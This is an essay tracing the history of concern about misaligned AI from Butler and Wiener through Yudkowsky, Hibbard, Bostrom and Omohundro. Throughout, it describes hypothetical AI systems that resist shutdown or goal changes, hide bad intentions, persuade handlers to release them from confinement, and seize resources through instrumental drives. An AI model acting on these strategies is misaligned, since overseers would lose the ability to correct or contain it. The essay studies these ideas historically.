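# Is Concern about Misaligned AI Older than Language Models? The Record since 2000

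## The question and what dates can settle

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. Small misalignments are common and mostly a nuisance, as when a chatbot praises a bad business plan because the people who rated its answers in training liked praise. The larger concern is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in almost every intellectual field. If such a system had goals that nobody chose for it, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Those who worry about this consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

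Most of the current public argument is about large language models, a kind of AI. Engineers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train them further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. People disagree over whether concern about misaligned AI began with these models or is older.

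In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, a January 2026 column for China Daily, Michael Edesess writes that talk of AI exploded after ChatGPT, and that some of the chatbots' stranger results gave rise to a group of people who warn of extinction. Edesess is a mathematician and economist who teaches at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. His main example is the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Edesess's explanation is that the chatbot's training text included hundreds or thousands of romance novels, and that when Roose asked about dark desires, it continued in the style of those novels. He says the "doomers" leap from such episodes to the end of humanity.

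Katja Grace, who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, remembers it differently. She wrote in 2026 that she had been near the middle of the worried community since at least 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. (She was answering a stronger accusation than Edesess's, namely that AI chief executives made the danger up to hype their products.)

Edesess's own evidence undermines his chronology. He takes the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the extreme statement of the doomers' case, but in 2001 its co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book-length treatment of how to make advanced AI safe.

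### Three questions in one quarrel

Getting the dates wrong undermines less of Edesess's column than his opponents might hope, because the dispute mixes three questions: when people first made the arguments, why particular people came to accept them, and whether the worry is correct.

Documents can settle when people first made the arguments. A cause can't come after its effect, so one reliably dated text from before the language models is enough to refute the claim that the models gave rise to the argument, provided the text contains the same argument.

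An argument can win most of its believers within a few months, decades after it was made. A chatbot might have frightened a reader in 2023 into accepting an argument made in 1960. So Edesess may be right about how many people hold these ideas and still wrong about where the ideas came from. The useful evidence for why particular people accepted the argument is what each of them said at the time, what they had seen by then, and what they stood to gain.

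Whether the worry is correct depends on whether the arguments hold and on how AI systems behave. Philosophers call judging a belief true or false by its origin the genetic fallacy. Asbestos is dangerous even if someone first hears so from a lawyer with asbestos clients, who has an interest in saying it. Both sides of this dispute can make the same mistake, either by arguing that the worry is false because companies invented it or by arguing that it is true because people raised it before those companies existed.

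The origin of a concern still matters when someone's word is the only evidence for it. Suppose a chief executive says that his product might one day end the world, and a listener has only his word to go on. If he would say the same thing even if it were false, his saying it is no evidence that it is true. But that doesn't affect the strength of any argument he gave for it.

Edesess also makes an argument about whether the concern is justified, which his problems with dates don't affect. He says the Bing chatbot did precisely what its designers built it to do, which was to produce the words most likely to follow. This seems to me too generous a use of "designed", since Microsoft presumably didn't want a search assistant that tries to break up a user's marriage. Imitation of romance novels may well explain how the chatbot departed from its makers' intentions, but it still departed from them.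 He also leaves out the further training, which is meant to make a model do something other than continue text in the likeliest way. He has a better point about the distance between one unsettling conversation and human extinction, because the Roose transcript alone would be very weak evidence for a risk of extinction.

### Four tests and five dates

Four tests help to keep the questions apart, whether the case in hand is a writer, a scientist, a company founder or a survey.

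The first criterion is the date, and a page printed at the time is better evidence than a recollection. The second is whether the text expresses the same concern. People have feared machines for many reasons, including unemployment, automated war and humiliation, and an old text about lost jobs is not an early version of the argument about misaligned goals. The third is what the speaker stood to gain, such as money, attention, research grants, book sales, or rules that would hamper a competitor. A gain doesn't prove insincerity, but its absence removes self-interest as an easy explanation. The last criterion is specificity. A claim that includes a mechanism or a year can be proved wrong, while "The machines will take over some day" is consistent with nearly any future in which they haven't done so yet. Vagueness also makes dating less reliable, because the vaguer a worry is, the easier it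 is to find an earlier text that seems to express it.

What a person could have been reacting to depends on which AI systems existed at the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with a neural network whose error rate was about 15 percent, against about 26 percent for the runner-up. That result persuaded much of the field that deep learning (the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data) was the approach to pursue. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could write a plausible paragraph but often became incoherent after that. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020 and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. ChatGPT brought a model of this family to the general public in November 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger one, came out in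 March 2023.

So a person on record before 2012 can't have been responding to the deep learning boom, let alone to chatbots. Between 2012 and 2019 deep learning is a possible influence and large language models hardly are. From 2020 to late 2022 specialists had GPT-3 to think about while most of the public had never heard of it, and after ChatGPT every explanation is open. (For people inside the companies the dates should move back some months, since they use models before release.)

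### Five precursors, 1863 to 1993

Histories of the subject tend to name the same few forerunners. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek in fiction, then the scientists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), compiled a longer timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It ends with Vernor Vinge in 1993 and gives the new idea that each entry contributed.

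The timeline is useful but needs some care. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, when he made it, and he labels old texts with new vocabulary. He finds the "treacherous turn" in a 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death, though the phrase comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that hadn't yet come out when he made the timeline. He also remarked in the comments that he had half hoped to find a good forgotten idea in the old literature but had found none. On his account, the later writers had missed no good ideas from the earlier ones, but this doesn't establish how much of the later argument the earlier writers had already made.

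For comparison, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes the mature argument. In this argument, machines become able to improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. They would be dangerous even if they were indifferent to people rather than hateful, because a powerful machine with some other goal would compete with people for the same resources.

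*Darwin Among the Machines* is easily early enough to count, but it contains very little concern about misalignment. Butler published it as a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, signed "Cellarius". He applies Darwin to machinery, from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and concludes that people are building their own successors. These successors will be free of avarice and jealousy, and will keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. Butler thinks we shall probably be better off for it, since the machines will depend on us to feed, repair and breed them. Yet in the second-to-last paragraph he demands the immediate destruction of every machine on earth. It is hard to know how seriously to take a letter in which he also imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines". Muehlhauser files it under existential risk, which seems generous, because Butler's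 fear is that people will lose first place, and no machine in the letter has a goal that anybody got wrong.

Turing raised the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing, a leading computer scientist, expected the loss of control as a fairly ordinary consequence of progress, but he didn't explain what the machines would do with control or why it would be bad for us.

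Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by rejecting the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put into it. The paper, which he adapted for the journal Science from a lecture of December 1959, gives the counterexample of a checkers program that adjusted its play in light of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the man who wrote it. Two years later, Good complained of a similar cliché, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to except when it goes wrong. Edesess's objection that a chatbot is "merely doing what it was programmed to do" is therefore decades older than ChatGPT.

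Wiener's argument has two parts. The first is that machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so an operator with a working off switch may not learn in time that he ought to use it. The second is that a machine may follow its instructions literally, as magic does in folklore, and produce a result its users don't want. He describes a bottle factory whose program maximises productivity and whose owner goes bankrupt because the bottles can't be sold. He also imagines a learning machine that trains for nuclear war on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory, and wins by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

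Wiener describes misalignment and a specific mechanism for it, though not under that name, in a leading scientific journal 62 years before ChatGPT. He gives no reason for the machine to resist being shut off, and his factory would stop if the owner reached the switch in time. He also does not expect machines to far surpass people soon. He thought the brain would stay ahead of them at some level for many years to come.

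Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected machines to overtake humans almost at once. In a 1959 report quoted by Muehlhauser, he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He said the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on whether the machines were given "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with that of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People would teach that last machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He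 wanted a single such machine in the end, under United Nations control, and his guess for the year was 1978.

The famous version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, from 1965 (some bibliographies have 1966). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building this machine early. A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who quote Good often leave out both the hopeful opening and the proviso. For example, organism.earth's collection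 of his quotations keeps the opening but replaces the proviso with a full stop.

By 1970 Good was considering whether people could keep a machine in check by switching it off. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine recommends who should operate it, picks older men who don't fear for their jobs, sees that they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots. He concludes that cutting the power is no safeguard and that people must watch the machine's "motivation" as they would a politician's. He asked for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. His worry is close to the modern one, but he assumes that the machine would mind being switched off and doesn't explain why a machine with a harmless-looking purpose would mind.

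None of these men had an AI product to sell. Good's 1959 paper was an IBM research report, and IBM sold computers, which gives weak grounds for suspecting a commercial motive. Good wanted the machine built soon, and his warning was not a call to stop.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. The essay forecasts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. It credits Good and distinguishes its subject from John von Neumann's earlier talk of a "singularity", which seems to have meant ordinary progress that keeps speeding up.

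Vinge adds an argument about confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a thin line of communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your time, he says, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. A superintelligence with any channel to the outside would therefore probably get out if it wanted to. Like Good, he leaves largely unexplained why it would want to. Wiener's point about badly chosen purposes had been in print for 33 years by then, but none of the five had combined it with Good's intelligence explosion to ask what a machine with an ordinary, slightly wrong goal would do once nobody could stop it.

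## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined Wiener's worry about badly chosen purposes to Good's intelligence explosion in 2001, at an institute that he had founded in order to build the machine. He was about twenty when he started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its purpose was to make advanced AI arrive sooner. (The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.)

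Eliezer Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence because of an argument about morality that he later disowned. He reasoned that if some things really are right or wrong, a superintelligence would find out which better than people can, and if nothing is, it doesn't matter what the machine does. Either way, the sensible course was to build it and let it decide. Both parts of the argument are flawed. A machine might work out what is right without having any reason to do it, and people who doubt that morality is objective still have every reason to avoid being killed.

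Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By his later account, he began working on how to give a machine good values as a fallback, in case he was wrong that it would find them on its own. By June 2001 he was writing that a badly designed superintelligence could wipe out humanity, though he still wanted his institute to build a well-designed one. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name, and he calls 2002 and 2003 borderline. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of autobiographical posts, he dates his training as a rationalist from the day he saw how badly he had gone wrong. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and turned to identifying and managing the risks. Yudkowsky and colleagues later described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

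Someone who describes realizing he was wrong has some reason to make his earlier views sound worse than they were, so these recollections need checking against what he wrote at the time. The long document from June 2001 is the most useful for this.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) runs to nearly 280 pages with its glossary and is dated 15 June 2001. The file now in circulation is a later version, with the institute's later name on its cover and a citation to a paper by Nick Bostrom under the publication year 2002, so some of the text may be newer than the date suggests. However, in May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, copied sentences from it into his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), and they match the present text word for word, although the section numbers have changed. At least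 those passages were therefore in print nine years before the ImageNet result.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He writes that the stakes are "simply, the future of humanity". He borrows the idea of existential risk from Bostrom, who had listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, in order of probability, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

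Much of the book rests on two meanings of the word "conservative". A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious forecaster of AI would likewise assume that progress will be slow and that somebody can shut the system down if the first version goes wrong. Yudkowsky thought a cautious designer must instead assume that the system might pass from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could probably hide its bad intentions if it tried, and that there might be no second attempt. His assumption that nobody can restrain an AI by force is therefore partly a safety margin, although he also thought a very fast transition was the most likely.

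His further argument for it concerns machines that can rewrite themselves. Suppose the designers add a rule forbidding something the system's goals would otherwise favour. The rule is code that the system can edit, and judged by the system's own goals it is a defect. The system can also edit any rules added to protect the first one. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he writes, and if it stops wanting to be friendly, "you've already lost". He concludes that designers have to build a system that would itself object to a harmful change in its goals.

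He did not expect machines to resent their masters. He argued that natural selection put selfishness and the urge to retaliate into animals, and that neither would appear in a program unless somebody put it there. A young AI punched on the nose would need some effort even to work out that the punch was aimed at it personally. He considered this one of the few reasons a friendly AI is possible, since its designers would have no inborn selfishness to suppress in it. He also catalogued ways a machine without human vices could still go wrong, labelling each "FoF", for failure of friendliness.

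Wireheading takes its name from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Suppose a machine keeps a counter of how many of its goals it has achieved. It might come to treat the counter as the real goal and use up whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. Yudkowsky presents this as a fallacy of his critics. He answers that a machine choosing between futures judges them by the goals it has now. If its goal is to reduce traffic accidents, it will see a future with a huge number in the counter and cars piled up on the roads as a fault to avoid. This answer seems sound if the designers managed to give the machine a goal about traffic, but it doesn't help if they only managed to give it a goal about the counter.

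A subgoal stomp happens when a step that a system takes toward a goal defeats the goal itself. Yudkowsky's example is a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone there, including whoever wanted the proof.

The story of a machine that dismantles the solar system to prove a conjecture has since become a standard way to explain why AI might be dangerous, and it is odd that Yudkowsky treats it mainly as an objection to rebut. He first attributes it to a sceptic who doubts that anyone can define friendliness. He replies that the story only works because everybody who hears it knows that the machine's action would be unfriendly. If a machine could fully share the understanding that lets people see this, he argues, its designers might not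 have to compromise at all. Later he considers how the disaster could happen. The machine might fail to think far enough ahead, but he suggests that a crude check, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, could tell it to think harder. In any case, he argues, a machine able to dismantle the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so isn't friendly. And if machines were prone to such errors, researchers would first see plenty of small ones in the laboratory, so "we won't be blindsided". The remaining possibility is that somebody makes proving the conjecture the machine's only ultimate goal, which he dismisses as "sheer gibbering stupidity".

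A few pages later, in the passage that matters most for the dates, Yudkowsky observes that certain subgoals are useful for so many different ultimate goals that they will turn up without anyone designing them in. He lists self-improvement and curiosity among the welcome ones. The unwelcome ones include protecting its present goals from change and "destructive conversion of human bodies into computronium", which means matter rearranged for computing. A machine might gain extremely little by converting the last bit of the solar system, but even that gain is a reason to do it unless something in its goals favours leaving things as they are. He also notes exceptions, such as a machine with a goal that it can achieve once and for all, which has no reason to survive afterwards.

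Good and Vinge had not explained why a machine would resist being switched off or shut in. This passage, written 21 years before ChatGPT, gives a reason that requires neither malice nor a survival instinct. It is an early statement of what people now call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Yudkowsky immediately adds that such subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a friendly machine would drop any subgoal that conflicted with friendliness.

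The book is also optimistic about engineering. It sketches how a system might slow itself down when people can't keep up with it. The system would count the improvements it makes to itself without supervision. At an illustrative threshold of 50,000, it would come to regard further growth as slightly undesirable and call its programmers, and at 51,000 it would go into stasis until they arrived. He predicted that a project would spend less than a tenth as many working hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. But he thought each year of faster chips would let less capable researchers build something dangerous, because more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but doesn't make it easier to understand how to build a friendly one.

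Yudkowsky opposed regulation, marking it with a minus sign in his table of contents. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. Politicians would prefer rules that sound unbreakable, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he had just spent a hundred pages explaining why those don't work. He also argued that an inspector couldn't tell whether a project had complied. A law requiring friendliness would be like a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which can make them write code that looks modular but can't ensure that it is. He thought giving up the technology altogether, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, was an even worse idea. A ban would leave the work to governments and factions that ignored it, and eventually, as computers got cheaper, to "a lone hacker in a basement".

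He recommended speeding up the technology one prefers, and in practice this meant supporting the Singularity Institute, which had its own project to build a friendly AI. He did have something to gain, since he asks for tax-deductible donations in the text, and a charity that depends on donations has a motive to make its cause sound momentous. But the sums were modest, he had no product to advertise, and he had given up other prospects. In a footnote he mentions that he had almost started an internet company, and that he had once planned to get rich first and do good with the money afterwards. Still, by 2001 a small charity had already published the complete argument that careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless people do, an argument that leaders of AI companies would later find appealing.

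### Hibbard on politics and happiness

Hibbard agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous, but in 2003 he criticised the institute for leaving out politics. Well-meaning individuals might come up with ideas for AI, he wrote, but wealthy organisations would buy those ideas or governments would seize them. The most powerful systems would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The owners of those computers would choose the systems' values, with companies choosing profit and states choosing political or military power. He argued that only a broad public movement could force such owners to protect everyone's interests, through a regulator with powers to monitor and enforce, much as governments already regulated cars and household chemicals.

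Hibbard also found the design too vague to bind anyone. The institute's guidelines called for systems that could recognise "valid" and "mistaken" goals, but gave no rigorous standard for either word. Yudkowsky's full definition of friendliness required a machine to know most of humanity well enough to separate what all people share from what is peculiar to each, which only a superintelligence could do. Until then the programmers would choose the values, and Hibbard thought this left the choice to whoever paid them. When the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, he did. During the exchange, he accused the institute's side of contempt for the general public and said they reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

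Hibbard seems to me to have had the stronger argument about the politics. In trusting the brightest researchers, Yudkowsky assumes that they would make the decisions, and he offers little reason to think that their employers would let them. His point that inspectors couldn't recognise a friendly AI is harder to answer, and giving a regulator the power to enforce rules wouldn't solve that problem.

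The two men also disagreed over what values to give the machine. In a 2001 article in a computer graphics journal, Hibbard had proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into a more powerful machine as its fixed basic values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. Finally, the machine would learn to predict future happiness, as investors' programs predict share prices, and act on its predictions.

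Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in a chapter that he circulated in draft in June 2006, and he asked whether a superintelligence built in this way would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He set it beside a story about the US Army. Researchers had trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest, and it succeeded, but the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. The network had learned to recognise the weather. (The story exists in several versions and may be a legend, but the error it illustrates is real enough.)

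Hibbard (2006) replied the next day on the same mailing lists, in *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky quotes three of his objections. The first was that he had never proposed to use neural networks like the army's. The second was that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human happiness more accurate than any person, which would certainly not mistake a molecular drawing for a happy human being. The third was that since 2004 he had favoured a different design, in which the machine keeps learning what counts as a human and what counts as happiness, and the people it currently recognises confirm or correct its judgement.

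Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that the problem lay in this whole way of training machines, not in the particular network. A network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, could have learned the same lesson about the weather. The mistake looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted, and the program contains only what the examples taught it. While the machine is weak, it can't cover anything with molecular smiles, so nobody has occasion to teach it that these don't count. Once it is strong enough, it can make so many tiny smiling faces that they outweigh people's frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the newer design.

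He could have explained that last remark, because the 2004 version has its own flaw. If the people the machine currently recognises decide who counts as a person, a machine that mistakes some pictures for people will include those pictures among the deciders.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a drawing from a human being, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a system can recognize a distinction without having goals that depend on it. He could fairly have replied that Yudkowsky had no working method either. Neither man had a program to run, so they could only argue about what an unspecified one would do if somebody wrote it.

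The exchange is also the best contemporary evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind. Hibbard argued in 2006 that a superintelligence would be too clever to make so silly an error. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001 about the machine and the Riemann hypothesis, though he was then assuming a machine that already had friendliness among its goals. He had also expected small mistakes in the laboratory to give warning of large ones. By 2006 he was describing a mistake that stays invisible until it is too late to correct. He told Hibbard that he too had spent some years judging a machine's stupidity by how far it was from what he wanted. He wrote that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, and conceded that anyone could legitimately quote it as an example of what not to do.

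### The chapter of 2006

Two days before that reply, Yudkowsky had announced the draft chapter as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 text to it. The version on the institute's site, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), is dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. This placed the subject beside chapters on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war for the first time.

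Yudkowsky opens by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argues that they most often do this by imagining the AI as a person. People evolved to predict others by asking what they would do in their place, which works because humans share most of their mental machinery. The method fails for a mind without that machinery, and we don't notice because we take the machinery for granted. He gives the example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, where the artist presumably never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

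He extends this into an argument about all possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny fraction. A trillion bits of information can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. The statement "all minds do X" then has that many chances to be false, while "at least one possible mind does X" has that many chances to be true. He concludes that we should distrust anyone who says that every superintelligence would be hostile, or that every one would be kind. He also mocks the related error of reasoning that because a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, the future will be full of them. This reasoning doesn't explain why a superintelligence would want to build them, and in his view predictions of utopia and of robot rebellion usually leave out the same step.

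The counting argument works against claims about all minds, but it doesn't show which minds engineers will make, because they don't pick them at random from all possible minds. An engineer who trains a machine on human behaviour might well end up with a mind similar to a human's. Yudkowsky needs another argument to show that a typical project would fail to achieve what people want, and he offers, in part, a classification of the ways to fail.

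He calls it a technical failure when a system doesn't do what its builders think it does because they misunderstood their own code, and a philosophical failure when they chose the wrong thing to build, so that even complete success would benefit nobody. His example of philosophical failure is communism, which many honest and intelligent people advocated in the nineteenth century with good intentions. If one of them had been able to program a superintelligence to bring communism about, the result might have been terrible even if the program had no bugs. He uses the army's tank detector to illustrate technical failure and puts Hibbard's proposal in the same section. The proposal would fit equally well under philosophical failure, because even a flawless detector of human happiness might lead a machine to keep everyone permanently drugged.

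Wiener's bottle factory would count as a philosophical failure in this scheme. Yudkowsky goes beyond Wiener by describing a system that nobody can correct once the mistake is discovered.

Yudkowsky also wrote that, as of 2006, AI researchers didn't regard Friendly AI as part of their problem. He could not cite a reference for this, he said, because the evidence was an absence of literature. There were no major works for him to build on, and his search had turned up mainly short, nontechnical papers by writers who seemed not to know of one another and whose only common reference was Asimov's robot stories.

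The remark is a little ungenerous. Hibbard had written a book about superintelligent machines, which Yudkowsky had read online while looking for something to quote against him. Bostrom had published on the subject too. But the remark fits Muehlhauser's fruitless search for forgotten ideas six years later. It also counts against one version of the case for an early origin, that a body of experts had been warning about misaligned AI for decades. In 2006 there were a few famous passages by dead or retired scientists, some science fiction, and a few living writers arguing mostly on the internet.

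### A few people and a pocket camera

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued on four mailing lists. One was for general AI, and the others were for people interested in transhumanism (the hope that technology will let people live far longer and become far more capable) or in the singularity. In 2006 the institute began a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, initially with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. A local newspaper called the first one a coming-out party for transhumanism. People in this small circle disagreed about much more than regulation. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent weeks debating how fast a machine could improve itself, and the institute later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

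The institute had only a handful of staff, and as late as 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Thiel and the Atkinses were wealthy enough to keep a few people writing, but nobody in those years could have joined for the pay. The large grants came long after the institute had made its arguments. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it a two-year grant of about 2.1 million dollars in 2019 and a further 7.7 million in 2020. Commercial advertising is therefore not a plausible explanation of what the members wrote. They did gain a good deal of meaning and status from belonging to a small group that believed it was working on the most important problem in the world.

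There was also little in the AI of the time to frighten them. IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Yudkowsky estimated that a single chip in March 2001 performed about a billion operations a second. He mentioned that IBM planned a machine a million times faster for 2005, which IBM achieved in 2008. In 2004, the US military held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the following year. In 2007, between the draft of Yudkowsky's chapter and its publication, Sony released a pocket camera that recognised smiling faces and photographed them automatically. The best Go program in 2008 could beat a professional if it started with an advantage of nine stones, which is what a strong player gives a beginner.

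## Omohundro and Bostrom: the general arguments, 2003 to 2014

In 2001 Yudkowsky explained why a machine with a harmless goal might seize resources and protect itself, but the explanation appeared deep in a long document that he soon disowned. The versions people debate today come mostly from Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Their arguments were short and general, with premises that critics could identify and challenge.

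### Paperclips

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave only three sentences and a reference to badly programmed superintelligence. The mistake he had in mind was promoting a subgoal to an ultimate goal, and his example was a machine that dismantles the solar system to do mathematics. Yudkowsky had used the same example the year before, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Bostrom gave no argument that such an accident was likely. He ranked it just below the risk that we live in a computer simulation that gets turned off and just above engineered plagues, and he offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

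The paperclips arrived in 2003. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses them twice. The first time, he wants to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity, with no wish to revolt, or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second time, he is describing an accident. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't say what the mistake was. (The familiar version, in which a stationery manufacturer gives a factory robot a careless order, is a later embellishment.)

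Bostrom explains why the machine would resist a change to its goals. If your top goal is X, and you expect that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, then the change is a bad idea by your present standards. Bostrom thought this was mostly good news. He reasoned that a friend wouldn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you, so a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly.

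Bostrom's argument applies to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, a condition that people often forget. It need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal. He recommended building superintelligence with a clear top goal, but this design would lock in a bad goal as firmly as a good one.

Like Vinge, Bostrom doubted that confinement would work, because a machine that could only exchange text with its handlers might persuade them to release it. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited was only a few role-playing games over the internet in which Yudkowsky had played the machine. Like Good, Bostrom wanted people to build superintelligence. He reasoned that it could protect us from other dangers, particularly weapons based on nanotechnology, so the overall risk would be lowest if people built it with great care and as soon as possible, although those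 two aims conflict.

### The chess robot

Omohundro gave a general account of what such a machine would do. He presented it at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, and his company, Self-Aware Systems, posted the paper on its website that November. Omohundro (2008) opens the paper, "The Basic AI Drives", by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answers that it will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully.

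Omohundro's company was working on self-improving AI, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. But his prediction that such a system would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess was unlikely to help sell one.

Everything in the paper rests on a premise about rational agents, which Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, takes from the economics of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent has a utility function, U, which scores possible futures, and a set of beliefs, P, about what its actions will lead to. It picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

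$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible outcomes. For the chess robot, U might be the total number of games it wins in a given outcome. When Omohundro says that the robot "wants" something, he means only that getting it raises this sum.

Omohundro knew that many AI systems don't maximise expected utility, but he claimed that self-improvement will push any design in this direction, because any other way of deciding wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in a circle, burning fuel and ending where it began. Other inconsistencies let a bookmaker sell the agent a set of bets that it finds individually acceptable but that together lose it money whatever happens. An agent with none of these weaknesses must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

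Evolution removes weaknesses in an animal's behavior only where they matter often enough. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, mistaking it for a rival. He thought a self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them.

This argument is weaker than it looks. As Bostrom later pointed out, an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. Thinking everything through also takes effort. The argument is partly circular too, because for wasted fuel to matter to a system, the system must already have a purpose that the fuel would serve. So the argument can't show how a system acquires goals in the first place, though it may show how one with roughly consistent goals becomes more consistent.

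The drives follow quickly if one grants the premise. In *AGI-08 Talk*, posted in 2009, Omohundro goes through them in the same order as the paper. The first is self-improvement, which arises because a better algorithm helps with every later task. This requires a system that gives weight to results far into the future and can alter itself. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid the alterations, because a machine with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code might build a second program to do the work instead.

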